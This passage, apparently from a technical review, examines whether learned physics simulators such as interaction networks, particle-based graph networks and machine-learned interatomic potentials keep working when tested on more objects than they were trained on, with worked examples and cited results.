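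Researchers could try the same with balls by training two simulators to fit four-ball scenes equally well while making their eight-ball predictions differ as much as possible. A wide gap would mean that a model of that design could pass the eight-ball test only because its training method tends to produce the right solution, or by luck. A narrow gap would be weaker evidence, because training might have failed to find the most extreme solutions. The procedure's guarantee also assumes that each property has a finite number of possible values, but a ball's position and velocity vary continuously.

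## Which features of a model's design let it handle more objects?

Several laws can fit the same four-ball data, so a model's predictions for eight balls depend partly on which laws its design can express and which of them training tends to find. Many of the designs that handle extra objects are variations on the interaction network of Battaglia and colleagues, which reuses the same two small neural networks for every object in the scene. One computes the effect of one object on another, and the other computes the resulting motion.

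### One prediction step

To predict how ball i will move, an interaction network makes three calculations:

e_ij = f_R(o_i, o_j, r_ij)

E_i = Σ e_ij, summed over every other ball j

next velocity of i = f_O(o_i, u_i, E_i)

Here o_i is the state of ball i, including its mass and size, and r_ij holds facts about the pair, such as how bouncy their collisions are. The first network, f_R, calculates the effect e_ij of ball j on ball i. The model adds up these effects, and the second network, f_O, combines the total with the ball's state and any outside influence u_i, such as gravity. The ball then moves at its new velocity for one time step.

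Suppose three equal balls are on a line. Ball 1 is moving right at speed 2 and has just touched ball 2, which is at rest. Ball 3 is far away and moving left at speed 1. When equal balls collide head-on and lose no energy, they exchange velocities. For simplicity, let each effect be a single number, the change in velocity, and let f_O add the total effect on a ball to its old velocity.

| Ball | Effects of the others | Total | Old velocity | New velocity |
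|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 from ball 2, 0 from ball 3 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 from ball 1, 0 from ball 3 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 from ball 1, 0 from ball 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With three balls, the model uses f_R six times and f_O three times. With a fourth ball, at rest and far from the others, it uses f_R twelve times and f_O four times. The fourth ball adds another zero to each of the first three balls' totals, so their predictions stay the same. No weight (learned number) in either network changes. With eight balls, the model would use f_R 56 times and f_O eight times.

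The merging step has to give the same result whatever order the effects come in, and a sum does. Battaglia and colleagues represent the walls of the box as objects of infinite mass, so the same f_R handles rebounds off walls. They also give the model a list of which objects can affect which. In their simulations of a string made of small masses, for example, each mass has spring connections only to its immediate neighbours. A longer string therefore has more spring connections in total, but each mass between the ends still has only two.

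### Why other networks struggle with a fifth ball

A simpler network could take the states of all four balls as one list of 16 numbers. Its first layer has a set of weights for each number, so a fifth ball would add four numbers that have no weights. Reserving space for eight balls and filling the unused places with zeros during training would make room for more balls, but the weights for places that always hold zeros would keep their random starting values, because training changes a weight in proportion to its input. Shuffling the balls among the eight places would fix this, but the network would still have to learn from the data that the same law applies in every place. Battaglia and colleagues compared their model with a network that took such a list. Even with the number of objects it was trained on, that network's predictions were barely better than assuming that every object keeps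 its current velocity.

An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory, can accept any number of balls. The one that Chang and colleagues used for comparison reads the states of the other balls in random order, then the state of the ball whose motion it must predict. In training it read at most four other balls, but in an eight-ball scene it reads seven. Nothing in the design makes it treat the seventh ball like the first or keep each ball's effect separate, though the extra balls may cause no trouble if its memory works like a running total.

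The LSTM that van Steenkiste and colleagues tested reads successive video frames instead of successive balls. Its performance relative to their baseline was also far worse with six to eight balls than with four. They suggest that its gates, which control what the memory keeps, let it learn a sophisticated solution too specialised to four balls.

Chang and colleagues' other comparison network is more informative because it has two of the interaction network's main features. It applies one shared function to every neighbouring ball and adds up the results. But that function takes in each neighbour alone, so the network can compute which balls collide only after it has merged all the neighbours into one total. Its rollouts failed, although the design could work in principle if each neighbour's contribution described a force field and the network then applied the sum of the fields to the ball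 in question. Sharing a function and adding up its outputs are therefore not enough to make a good simulator, and it also seems to matter that the function takes in both members of a pair.

Veerapaneni, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2019), in *Entity Abstraction in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the sharing of functions across objects to every part of a model that learns from images. Their model, OP3, predicts how blocks fall and stack. It uses one function for how a block behaves by itself and another for the effect of one block on another. It sums these effects, as an interaction network does. One shared function draws each block, and another infers each block's slot from the image. The researchers trained OP3 on scenes with up to five blocks and tested it with up to nine.

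Some rival models share functions across objects in the dynamics model but not in the part that reads images. That part assigns each object to a fixed place in its output, so it may have no place for a ninth block even if the dynamics model could handle one.

If every slot starts with the same contents and the same function updates each one from the same image, the slots stay identical. OP3 therefore starts them with random noise and refines them over several rounds, using the errors in its reconstruction of the image. If this process puts two blocks in one slot, the pair function receives the wrong objects.

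### Ignoring balls that are too far away

In the three-ball example, distant balls had an effect of exactly zero. A trained f_R will usually give them a small effect. If each irrelevant ball adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, these errors add up to 0.02 for a ball in one collision in a four-ball scene, and to 0.06 in an eight-ball scene.

The distance limit in Chang and colleagues' Neural Physics Engine removes these errors by leaving distant balls out of the sum. Conventional physics engines similarly use a quick check to find the pairs that might touch, then run a slower calculation on only those pairs. Without the limit, the model predicted no better than the two comparison networks, even though it still had its pair function.

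Balls cannot overlap, so only about a dozen equal balls fit within 3.5 radii of another. The distance limit therefore caps the number of terms in the sum, but this cap is well above the four neighbours a ball could have in training.

The designer has to choose the distance limit by hand to suit the size and top speed of the balls. If it is too short, two balls can collide within one time step before either is included in the other's sum.

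Van Steenkiste and colleagues let their model learn which objects to ignore. It calculates a number α_ij between 0 and 1 for each pair and multiplies the effect by it before adding:

E_i = Σ α_ij e_ij

This method is a form of attention, in which a model learns how much weight to give each input. The learned weights rose above zero when balls collided, so they served roughly the same purpose as the distance limit without anyone having to specify a distance.

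The researchers also trained a version without these weights. It did as well as the full model on four balls, so testing only on four would not have shown a difference, but it did worse on six to eight. They think this was probably because the sum went outside its usual range. The full test used eight slots instead of the five used in training, so each sum grew from four terms to seven. The pair function could in principle have learned to output zero for distant balls, but training on four balls did little to make it that exact.

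Learned weights can still fail, because the neural network that produces them may give the wrong weight to a kind of encounter that was rare in training. Weights that are small but above zero also only partly solve the original problem, because their contributions add up as objects are added.

### When a sum gets larger than it ever was in training

Ignoring distant objects doesn't help when every object affects all the others, as under gravity. With more bodies in the scene, the second network, f_O, may receive a larger total than any in its training.

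In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how networks behave on inputs outside their training range. They looked mainly at networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Battaglia and colleagues also used ReLU units. Xu and colleagues proved that the output of an idealised, infinitely wide two-layer network approaches a straight line as the input moves away from the origin in any direction. In experiments with ordinary networks, the output became nearly straight almost as soon as the input left the training range, and straight lines fitted the outputs with an R² above 0.99.

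Such a network will therefore get most curved relationships wrong outside its training range, but it can get a linear relationship right if the training data cover every direction. This may help interaction networks, since f_O may only have to add a total effect to the old velocity, which is a linear operation. However, training doesn't ensure that f_R outputs effects that can be added directly to the velocity. If f_R represents them in another way, f_O may need a curved function to convert their total into a velocity change, and that function may fail on totals larger than those in training.

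Xu and colleagues tested the idea on bodies attracted by gravity. A network given the masses, positions and velocities had to learn the nonlinear relation between distance and force, and it predicted poorly for masses or distances outside the training range. The researchers then added an input for each pair of bodies, m_j(x_j − x_i)/d³, where m_j is the other body's mass, x_i and x_j are the two positions and d is the distance between them. This left only linear steps to learn, and the predictions improved. The new input can be calculated from the original ones, but it already contains most of the law of gravity. The test varied masses and distances, so it supports the account of extrapolation but doesn't directly show what happens with more bodies.

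Some problems need an operation other than a sum. To find the shortest route through a network of roads, for example, one can repeatedly calculate

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u)

If the design already takes the minimum, the learned part only needs to add two numbers. If the design takes a sum instead, the learned part has to approximate a minimum, which is not linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated better on this task. Networks with a built-in maximum did better at finding the largest number of links at any point in a graph, and the researchers proved that sum-based networks don't extrapolate well on that task.

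Forces add, so a sum is the natural way to combine them, provided that f_O can handle larger totals. A maximum would suit some collisions, because extra zeros would not change it, but it would leave out one of the impacts when two balls hit a third at the same moment.

### Averages and softmax attention

Averaging the effects of the other objects keeps the total from growing, but it dilutes each one. Suppose a ball is touching only one other, and only that one affects it. In a four-ball scene, the touching ball has a third of the weight in the average, and a model can compensate by learning effects three times too large. In an eight-ball scene, that weight falls to a seventh, so the model predicts only 3/7 of the correct change in velocity.

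Softmax attention, which transformers use, is an average with learned weights. The model gives each candidate j a score s_j, and its weight is

w_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

where the sum covers all the candidates. A higher score gives a higher weight, and the weights always add up to one. If the relevant ball scores 3 points more than each of the others, its weight in a scene of n balls is e³/(e³ + n − 2), since the receiving ball is not a candidate.

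| Balls in the scene | Weight in a sum | Weight in an average | Weight with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

To keep the weight at 0.91, the model would have to raise the advantage from 3 to about 4.1 with eight balls and to about 6.2 with 50. Training on four balls doesn't teach it to do this.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that this spreading is unavoidable when scores stay within fixed limits. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, none of the n candidates can have a weight above e^δ/n, so every weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. The paper also proves that scores do stay within fixed limits in transformers with a finite vocabulary, if attention covers the whole input.

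A small model with one softmax attention step was trained to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 89.7% with 128 and 53.8% with 1,024. The items came from the same range of values throughout, so only their number changed.

How much this matters for eight balls depends on the gap between scores. In one version of the language model Gemma, the researchers measured an average gap of 5.7 between the highest and lowest scores. If a relevant ball scored that much higher than every other ball, it would get 98% of the weight in an eight-ball scene, but only half with about 300 other candidates. The theorem therefore matters more for scenes with hundreds of objects than for the usual count tests.

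Softmax weights add up to one, so they produce an average, which leaves out the extra force when more bodies pull in the same direction. To predict that force, the model would need another way to represent how many bodies there are.

Veličković and colleagues tried sharpening the attention weights automatically when they became too spread out. This raised accuracy at 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%, but they stress that the theorem still applies. They also suggest using weights that don't compete with one another, as van Steenkiste and colleagues did. Adding a ninth ball then leaves the other weights unchanged, although such weights make it harder to rank the candidates. Another option is to limit attention to nearby items, but a neighbourhood can still contain more items than the model was trained on.

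*Going with the Flow* (2025) compares several networks on a different task, estimating how much influence each player has in a cooperative game. It reports that GAT, the network with softmax attention, was the only one to transfer poorly both from small graphs to large ones and from large to small. GINE, which sums the messages from neighbouring points, was the most reliable. This fits the theory, but the networks differ in other ways too, so softmax may not fully explain GAT's poor transfer.

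### When a push passes through several balls

In a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls, hitting the first ball makes the last one swing up almost at once. An interaction network passes effects directly from one object to another, and only once per time step. If it connects only neighbouring balls, the push can't reach the far end in time. If it connects every pair, the pair function f_R still can't calculate the first ball's effect on the last, because it receives those two balls but no information about whether others fill the gap between them.

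Li, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Propagation Networks for Model-Based Control Under Partial Observation*, solve this by passing effects several times within each time step. Every object has a temporary message h, which starts at zero. In round l, the model calculates

e_ij(l) = f_R(o_i, o_j, r_ij, h_i(l−1), h_j(l−1))

h_i(l) = f_O(o_i, Σ e_ij(l))

and the messages after the last round give the next state. Suppose ball 1 strikes ball 2, which is touching ball 3. In the first round, ball 2 receives the push, but ball 3 does not, because its only neighbour is still at rest. In the second round, ball 2's message contains the push, so f_R can pass it on to ball 3.

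With only one round, the model is an ordinary interaction network. On a five-ball cradle, the interaction network's predicted positions had a mean squared error of 336.46 over 1,000 steps, compared with 7.85 for the propagation network. In the interaction network's simulation, the last ball began to rise before the first collision.

The number of message-passing rounds limits how long a row the model can handle. Three rounds carry a push across three contacts, which is enough for four balls in a row. A row of eight balls has seven contacts, so a three-round model can't carry the push to the end even if it has the right rule for each contact. If all rounds share weights, the designer could run more of them at test time, but the extra rounds would start from messages that never occurred in training.

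Li and colleagues also trained models on a rope of 15 masses and tested them on ropes of 10 to 20. The propagation network predicted the rope's motion much better than the interaction network. Three rounds gave a good balance of accuracy and speed, while a simpler version of the model did best with two and generalised less well with more. A controller that learned to move the rope without a dynamics model needed an input of fixed length, so it could not run on ropes with a different number of masses.

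*Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) makes a related distinction in its error bounds for graph networks, between how far information can reach and how accurate each update is. Adding rounds lets information reach farther but can make accurate updates harder to achieve.

### Larger graphs and unfamiliar neighbourhoods

Yehudai and colleagues explain why extra rounds can make a graph network worse at handling larger graphs. After one round, the network's output for a point can depend on how many neighbours that point has. After two, it can also depend on how many neighbours each of those has. Each round therefore divides the points into more kinds, and a larger graph is more likely to contain kinds that were absent from training. In their experiments, deeper networks had more trouble with larger graphs. A model of balls needs extra rounds for a long row, but those rounds also expose it to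 more unfamiliar arrangements.

They proved that a sufficiently large network can give correct outputs for every familiar kind of neighbourhood and arbitrary outputs for the rest. As with the five-ball forces discussed earlier, this proof doesn't show whether ordinary training would find the bad solution. They showed that it does for one simple task, counting the links in a graph, when the training graphs are too alike. A one-layer network can count links correctly in graphs of any size, but training it on such graphs from random starting weights leads, with probability one, to a solution that fails on other sizes. The correct solution does not, in general, have the smallest weights, so the usual penalties on large weights don't select it.

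More varied training can help. In Yehudai and colleagues' artificial tasks, adding even one labelled example from the larger graphs significantly improved the results. The equivalent for a count test would be adding a few eight-ball scenes to the training data. That would be a sensible way to build a better simulator, but eight-ball scenes would no longer test whether the model can handle more balls than it was trained on.

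The right design can also help a model handle more objects without larger training examples. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) reports that networks with a suitable structure and a specially designed training penalty had no more error on graphs of 1,024 points than on graphs of 64. A standard graph network failed to generalise to the new graphs at all. Across sizes, this penalty also gave better results than ordinary penalties on the weights.

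How well a network handles larger graphs can depend greatly on whether it predicts something about each point or about the whole graph. *GraphUniverse* (2025) describes networks trained on graphs of 50 to 200 points and tested on graphs of up to 700. When the networks assigned each point to a community, accuracy fell by only about 2%, because the answer depended mostly on nearby points. When the task was to count the triangles in a graph, a standard sum-based network did well at the training sizes but failed on larger graphs.

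Estimating the total energy of a scene differs from predicting the motion of each ball because the total grows with the number of objects. Battaglia and colleagues' model for estimating energy adds up a contribution from every object and passes the sum through another network. In larger scenes, that network would have to extrapolate to larger sums.

Other theoretical work treats graphs of different sizes as approximations to a common limit, and proves that a network's error carries over from one size to another. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* reviews these guarantees, which seem better suited to large graphs than to a step from four balls to eight, because neither scene may be close to the limit.

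In *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?*, Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein (2026) ran the recent test closest to a physical simulation. They trained neural networks to predict quantities that change continuously at each point of a graph, such as the level of infection in an epidemic or the activity of a brain region. The true rule for each point added a term for the point itself to a sum of effects from its neighbours. They gave the neural networks the same form, which made this a best case for generalisation, then trained them on graphs of 64 points and tested them on graphs of up to 8,192.

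When most points had similar numbers of neighbours, the error rose little or not at all, even on graphs 128 times as large. When some points were hubs with many more neighbours than average, the error rose noticeably for four of the five kinds of system, all except the epidemic model. In three of those four, a point's value grows with its number of neighbours, so the hubs of a large graph reach values that never occurred in training.

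This suggests that a simulator can fail even if its sum has the right form and its neighbourhoods are not unusually crowded at first. When more bodies attract one another in the same space, they can reach higher speeds than any body in the training scenes, so the model may have to apply f_R and f_O to unfamiliar speeds as well as to a new number of bodies. Elastic collisions between balls carry less of this risk because they only redistribute the energy the balls already have.

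## How well do models do when they are given the true state of every object?

When a model receives the true position, velocity and mass of every object, its errors come from its dynamics model, since it has no image to misread. These errors usually rise as researchers add objects, so to score the model fairly, they have to separate the difficulty of fuller scenes from the effect of having trained on a different number of objects.

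### How much harder a fuller box is

Suppose N balls of radius r move around a box of area A. Two balls collide when their centres come within 2r of each other, so a moving ball sweeps out a strip 4r wide and hits any ball whose centre lies in it. If v is the average speed of one ball relative to another, each ball's rate of collisions with other balls is roughly

4rv(N − 1)/A

Going from four balls to eight in the same box multiplies each ball's collision rate by 7/3, or about 2.3. There are also twice as many balls, so the total number of collisions rises by a factor of about 4.7. These estimates leave out the space the balls take up, which raises the rate further in a crowded box.

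The extra collisions also make errors grow faster. A ball that strikes another slightly off the correct spot leaves at a slightly wrong angle, and its position error then grows with the distance it travels before its next collision. Suppose each collision in the four-ball box multiplies the error by 10. With eight balls, the distance between collisions is only 3/7 as long, so each collision multiplies the error by about 4.3. But a ball in the eight-ball box has seven collisions in the time a ball in the four-ball box has three. Over that time, the error grows by a factor of 10³ = 1,000 with four balls and 4.3⁷, or about 27,000, with eight. A model with the same small flaw in both boxes would therefore have about 27 times as much error with eight balls, until the errors became as large as the box.

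One way to allow for this is to compare the model with a constant-velocity baseline, which predicts that every object will keep its present velocity. The baseline's error measures how much velocities change in one step, and therefore how much there is to predict. The stricter comparison is the transfer error divided by the within-count error.

Doubling the area of the box along with the number of balls, as suggested earlier, removes most of the extra difficulty, but going from four balls to eight still gives each ball about 17% more collisions. The collision rate stays constant only if (N − 1)/A does, so eight balls need 7/3 times the area that four do. However, a larger box puts balls at coordinates outside the training range, which penalises a model that takes absolute positions as input. For rollouts, another option is to compare errors after the same number of collisions per ball instead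 of the same number of time steps.

### Interaction networks on more and fewer objects

The results for interaction networks are unusually easy to interpret because Battaglia and colleagues published both the baseline errors and the errors for the number of objects used in training. They trained the networks on six bodies attracted by gravity, six bouncing balls, or a string of 15 masses. The table shows the mean squared error in the velocities predicted one step ahead.

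| Test scene | Constant velocity | Within-count error | Transfer error | Transfer ÷ within-count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bodies | 45 | 0.21 | 0.052 | 0.25 |
| 12 bodies | 166 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 balls | 0.054 | 0.0053 | 0.0053 | 1.0 |
| 9 balls | 0.084 | 0.0019 | 0.004 | 2.1 |
| 5 masses | 0.0080 | 0.0030 | 0.00052 | 0.17 |
| 30 masses | 0.010 | 0.00066 | 0.00074 | 1.1 |

Most of the increase in the gravity model's error from six bodies to twelve came from the harder scenes. The model was trained on six bodies, and its error was 0.25 on six and 7.8 on twelve, 31 times as large. A model trained on twelve bodies had an error of 5.2 on twelve, 21 times the six-body figure, so testing on more bodies than in training added only a further factor of 1.5. On twelve bodies, the error of the model trained on six was still about 95% lower than that of a constant-velocity prediction.

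The twelve-body scenes were harder partly because they were denser. The bodies started within the same range of distances from the centre regardless of their number, while the number of pairs rose from 15 with six bodies to 66 with twelve. Gravity is strongest at short distances, so a few close encounters probably caused much of the squared error.

With bouncing balls, the raw error only doubled, from 0.0020 with six balls to 0.004 with nine. But a model trained on nine balls had an error of 0.0019, so the whole increase came from testing the model on more balls than it was trained on. Judged against a model trained on the larger number of objects, the model did worse with balls than with gravity, even though its raw error rose far less.

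Doubling the string's length added very little transfer error, less than changing how the string was attached. The training strings had one end pinned in place. On strings of the same length with both ends free, the transfer error was 0.0014, compared with 0.0010 for a model trained on such strings. This fits the earlier argument about local novelty, because a longer string mostly repeats familiar neighbourhoods, while a change at the ends creates a new one.

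When tested on fewer objects than it was trained on, the model sometimes did better than one trained on the smaller scenes. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that this is because its training included more examples of objects interacting. A six-body scene contains 30 gravitational effects of one body on another, while a three-body scene contains six, so the same number of scenes provides five times as many examples.

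A twelve-body scene contains 132 such effects, so the model trained on twelve bodies had more than four times as many examples as the model trained on six. Some of its advantage may come from those extra examples rather than from training on the right number of bodies. Training both models on the same number of pairs would test this. Repeated training runs would also help, because a gap as small as 0.00074 against 0.00066 could easily be chance.

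All these errors are for a single one-millisecond time step. Battaglia and colleagues also ran long rollouts with numbers of objects the model hadn't been trained on, but they judged these by eye. The videos usually looked the same to them as true simulations, although the exact paths could soon diverge because gravitating bodies, like colliding balls, are chaotic.

### The Neural Physics Engine

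After training on three to five balls, Chang and colleagues' model drifted more slowly than its two comparison networks in rollouts with six to eight balls. Its error in predicting the next velocity was also roughly three to ten times lower than theirs.

The pairwise design did better than the alternatives in this comparison, as it also did when the number of balls stayed at four. The comparison doesn't show how much the extra balls worsened its predictions. To measure that, Chang and colleagues would have needed a version trained on six to eight balls.

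Another of their experiments is less sensitive to chaos. They gave each ball a mass of 1, 5 or 25, then used the trained model to infer the mass of a ball in a collision. They ran the model with each of the three masses and chose the mass that gave the most accurate prediction. This was right about 90% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and accuracy was similar for the numbers of balls seen in training and for larger numbers.

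Each judgement depends on a short prediction around a collision, so errors have little time to build up. The result is therefore good evidence that the model's collision rule still worked in the scenes with more objects. But the candidate masses differ by at least a factor of five, so a fairly inaccurate rule could still pick the right mass.

### Tens of thousands of particles

Simulators that represent materials as particles have handled much larger increases in number between training and testing. In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict the acceleration of each particle in water, sand or a thick paste. The networks pass messages between particles within a fixed distance of one another, in ten rounds per time step.

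One model learned from scenes of water flowing over ramps, each with about 2,500 particles. In one test, water kept pouring in until the scene contained 28,000 particles. In another, the scene's area was 32 times as large and it ended with 85,000 particles, 34 times as many as in training, so the density was close to that of the training scenes. This second test also ran for 5,000 steps, eight times as long as the training scenes.

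Water makes this kind of test easier because adding more of it mostly fills more space instead of packing the particles closer together. A particle in the middle of a pool has about the same number of neighbours whether the pool contains 2,000 particles or 80,000. One training scene already contains thousands of such neighbourhoods, along with others at the surface and against the walls.

Other results from Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that more particles don't make a single step harder to predict. They trained and tested separate models on falling drops of water, one with up to 1,000 particles and the other with up to 7,100. The one-step error was 1.52 × 10⁻⁹ for the smaller scenes and 1.23 × 10⁻⁹ for the larger ones. The rollout error was 7.0 × 10⁻³ for the smaller scenes and 14.9 × 10⁻³ for the larger ones, which suggests that errors still built up more over time in the larger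 scenes.

The researchers reported that the motion in the 28,000-particle test looked similar to the true simulation, but they gave no error figure for it or for the 85,000-particle test. A visual check can reveal water that explodes or passes through a wall, but it is much less likely to reveal that a flow is slightly too fast, since viewers can't follow thousands of particles. Particle-by-particle error can be too strict a measure for chaotic flows, because it can be large even when a flow is right in every respect except where individual particles end up. For some other tests, the researchers also compared the overall distribution of particles, which avoids this problem.

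*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) describes a particle simulator that was trained on collapsing columns of grains with a single barrier in their path and then made accurate predictions with several barriers. But it notes that most demonstrations use 1,000 to 10,000 particles, while studies of how much weight a foundation can bear often need one million to ten million. Memory use is one obstacle because it grows with the number of particles times the average number of neighbours per particle.

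### Solid objects with complicated shapes

Solid objects are harder to simulate than water in one respect, because a small error at a corner can send a whole object spinning the wrong way. The simulator in *Learning rigid dynamics with face interaction graph networks* (2022) handles contact by passing messages between nearby faces of the objects' surfaces. This takes a lot of memory, and *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024) reports that results for learned simulators of this kind had generally been limited to fewer than ten objects.

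Newer models can handle hundreds of objects, but their large test scenes don't always contain more objects than the scenes they were trained on. *RigidFormer* (2026) describes a model that simulates a wrecking ball hitting 64, 125 or 216 cubes, after training on scenes of up to the same size. After 50 steps, its position errors were 1.21 metres with 64 cubes, 0.69 with 125 and 0.13 with 216. The researchers point out that the scenes also differ in other ways, so these results don't show that extra cubes make prediction easier.

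Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *RiCo*, trained a model on scenes of 3 to 10 objects and tested it on three scenes of 270 objects each. The model connects points on each object's surface to nearby points on other objects, then combines these contacts to predict how the whole object moves.

The model's position errors were 0.017 to 0.029 metres after 120 steps and 0.71 to 0.84 metres after 360 steps. Its orientation errors after 360 steps were 78 to 90 degrees, compared with an average of about 126 degrees for an object turned at random.

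The early errors make the model look better than it is, because most collisions happened later. On familiar scenes of 3 to 10 objects, the same model already had a position error of 0.11 metres after 100 steps. The late errors may exaggerate its weakness, since chaos could have produced large errors even in a model trained on 270 objects. Ouyang and colleagues didn't train such a model for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the error came from testing the model on more objects than it was trained on and how much came from the difficulty of the scenes.

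They also measured how much solid objects overlap, compared with the true simulation. This would help here because chaos can explain why a model puts an object in the wrong place after many collisions, but not why it puts one object inside another. In familiar scenes, overlaps averaged about 2 millimetres deeper than the true ones in their model, and more than 260 millimetres deeper in two rival models.

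In a smaller test, *EqCollide* (2025) trained a model on collisions between two deformable objects, then ran it on scenes with more objects. The model's predictions were usable, but had larger visible errors than in two-object scenes.

### Atoms, where the test is routine

Chemists and materials scientists run a version of the count test whenever they use a machine-learned interatomic potential, a type of force-predicting model. The training data come from quantum-mechanical calculations that are too slow for large systems, so researchers train on small systems and simulate larger ones. These simulations now reach millions of atoms, according to *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026).

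Most potentials use the atoms within a fixed distance of each atom, usually around 5 or 6 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With a limit of 5 ångströms and two rounds of message passing, information can travel up to 10 ångströms if there are atoms in between to carry it.

Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, expect a truly general potential to generalise compositionally, meaning that a model trained only on the local surroundings found in a polymer's building blocks should be able to describe the whole polymer. They cite models that were trained on small molecules and clusters and then worked on liquids and solids, which they call unexpected. But they think doing this for every kind of system will probably require treating long-range forces separately.

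Small systems can also misrepresent large ones. Researchers often simulate a small cell of atoms that repeats in every direction, so an atom's more distant neighbours are copies of nearer ones. *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports that training on small cells saved a lot of computation but gave larger force errors in tests and biased the predicted forces towards zero, perhaps because the repetition made the training structures too much like crystals.

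### When distant charges matter

Electric forces cause a more basic problem, because the energy between two charges falls only in proportion to 1/distance. Wong, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Range Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Defect Energetics in SrTiO3*, studied this problem in strontium titanate, a crystal made of charged atoms. They removed one strontium and one oxygen atom, which leaves two gaps that act like opposite charges, and examined how the energy changed with the distance between the gaps. They calculated the correct energies from the exact law for electric charges, so errors in the reference data could not affect the result.

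Four models were trained on cells of up to about 1,700 atoms and tested on cells of about 5,000. The short-range model, MACE, failed. Two versions of it with an added term for electric energy, MACE-LES and MACE-POLAR, succeeded, as did LOREM, which handles long-range forces in another way.

In a simpler test, Wong and colleagues trained the three models on two opposite charges in an otherwise empty box 80 ångströms wide, then tested them in a box 120 ångströms wide. MACE-LES and MACE-POLAR still predicted the energies correctly, but LOREM's predictions deviated substantially. LOREM calculates electric effects as part of its message passing, then uses a neural network to turn the result into an energy. MACE-LES and MACE-POLAR calculate electric energy directly from a formula in which it falls as 1/distance, so much of the law was built in before training. The same was true of the gravity input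 that Xu and colleagues added to their network.

Researchers usually divide the energy error by the number of atoms, which can hide failures like MACE's. A common target is one thousandth of an electronvolt per atom. In a cell of 5,000 atoms, that allows a total error of 5 electronvolts, so a model can meet the target and still be badly wrong about two missing atoms. Wong and colleagues therefore also checked whether the energy changed correctly as the gaps moved apart.

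Errors in the total energy don't all grow at the same rate either. If a model makes the same error for every atom, doubling the number of atoms doubles the total error. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total grows only by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a study of liquid water that found both patterns at once. We therefore can't tell from a test on one larger system how the error will grow in still larger ones.

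### A failure that appears only in large systems

Water molecules have a slightly positive side and a slightly negative side. In a real layer of water, electric forces resist many molecules lining up in the same direction, but a short-range potential can't represent this resistance over long distances. Parker, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences in *False Metallization in Short-Ranged Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*.

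A short-range and a long-range version of MACE, both trained on simulations of water next to copper, had similar errors on test structures, and their simulations spread the water's atoms across the layer in almost the same way. But in about 26% of the structures that the short-range version generated, the molecules had lined up so strongly that, according to a quantum calculation, the water would conduct electricity like a metal. This almost never happened in the reference simulations, which the long-range version closely matched.

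They then simulated layers of water in a vacuum with different thicknesses. In layers about 15 ångströms thick, both versions gave similar results. In thicker layers, the short-range version let the alignments of distant groups of molecules vary independently, so the variance of the total alignment grew in proportion to the number of molecules. The voltage across the layer grows with the total alignment, and a high enough voltage stops the simulated water from being an insulator. With the long-range version, the total alignment levelled off as the layers got thicker.

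A test with only slightly more molecules would not have revealed this failure, because the voltage has to build up before the error becomes visible. In repeating boxes of water, the short-range models behaved differently from the long-range one only when the box was at least about four times as long as the distance over which they could carry information.

Parker and colleagues tried to fix the short-range model by extending its range and adding training examples with strongly aligned molecules. Together, these changes brought it close to the reference simulations, but it failed again when they made the water layer thicker. They conclude that short-range models will inevitably fail in large enough systems of this kind. Such models still reproduce most properties of uniform water well. Creed and colleagues note that long-range forces matter more where a system is uneven, such as at a surface.

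Automatic warnings that a structure is unfamiliar may also become less reliable in larger systems. Some methods estimate the model's uncertainty about each atom and base the warning on the highest value. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* reports that this maximum rises with the size of ordinary systems but stays about the same in systems with a defect. One likely reason for the rise is that a larger system has more atoms, any of which could have an extreme value. In a large enough system, the maximum no longer distinguishes ordinary structures from unfamiliar ones.

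Another way to include long-range forces is to let every atom exchange information with every other. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) introduced a test that pulls molecules apart and scores distances below and above about 6 ångströms separately. The small and medium models in *UMA* (2025) have the same distance limit and can treat a molecule 7 ångströms from a surface as if the surface had no effect on it.

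*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) reports that a model with attention between all atoms had about 90% less error at long distances than the next best model. The model also made especially large gains on biomolecules, the largest systems in that dataset. The pulling test changes the distance between molecules but not their number, so it doesn't show whether attention between all atoms would still work in systems much larger than those in training.

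## How well do models do when they must find the objects in video?

A model given only video has to separate the objects, track each one from frame to frame, and predict how they will move. All three steps get harder with more objects, so a model may fail on a crowded video even if it has learned exactly how two balls collide.

### How mistakes about objects become mistakes about motion

Suppose a model sometimes puts two balls in one slot. Four balls form six pairs that could merge, and eight balls form 28. If every pair has the same small chance of merging, a model that separates all the balls in 90% of four-ball scenes will do so in only about 61% of eight-ball scenes (0.9^(28/6)). In the other 39%, even a perfect dynamics model would start from the wrong objects.

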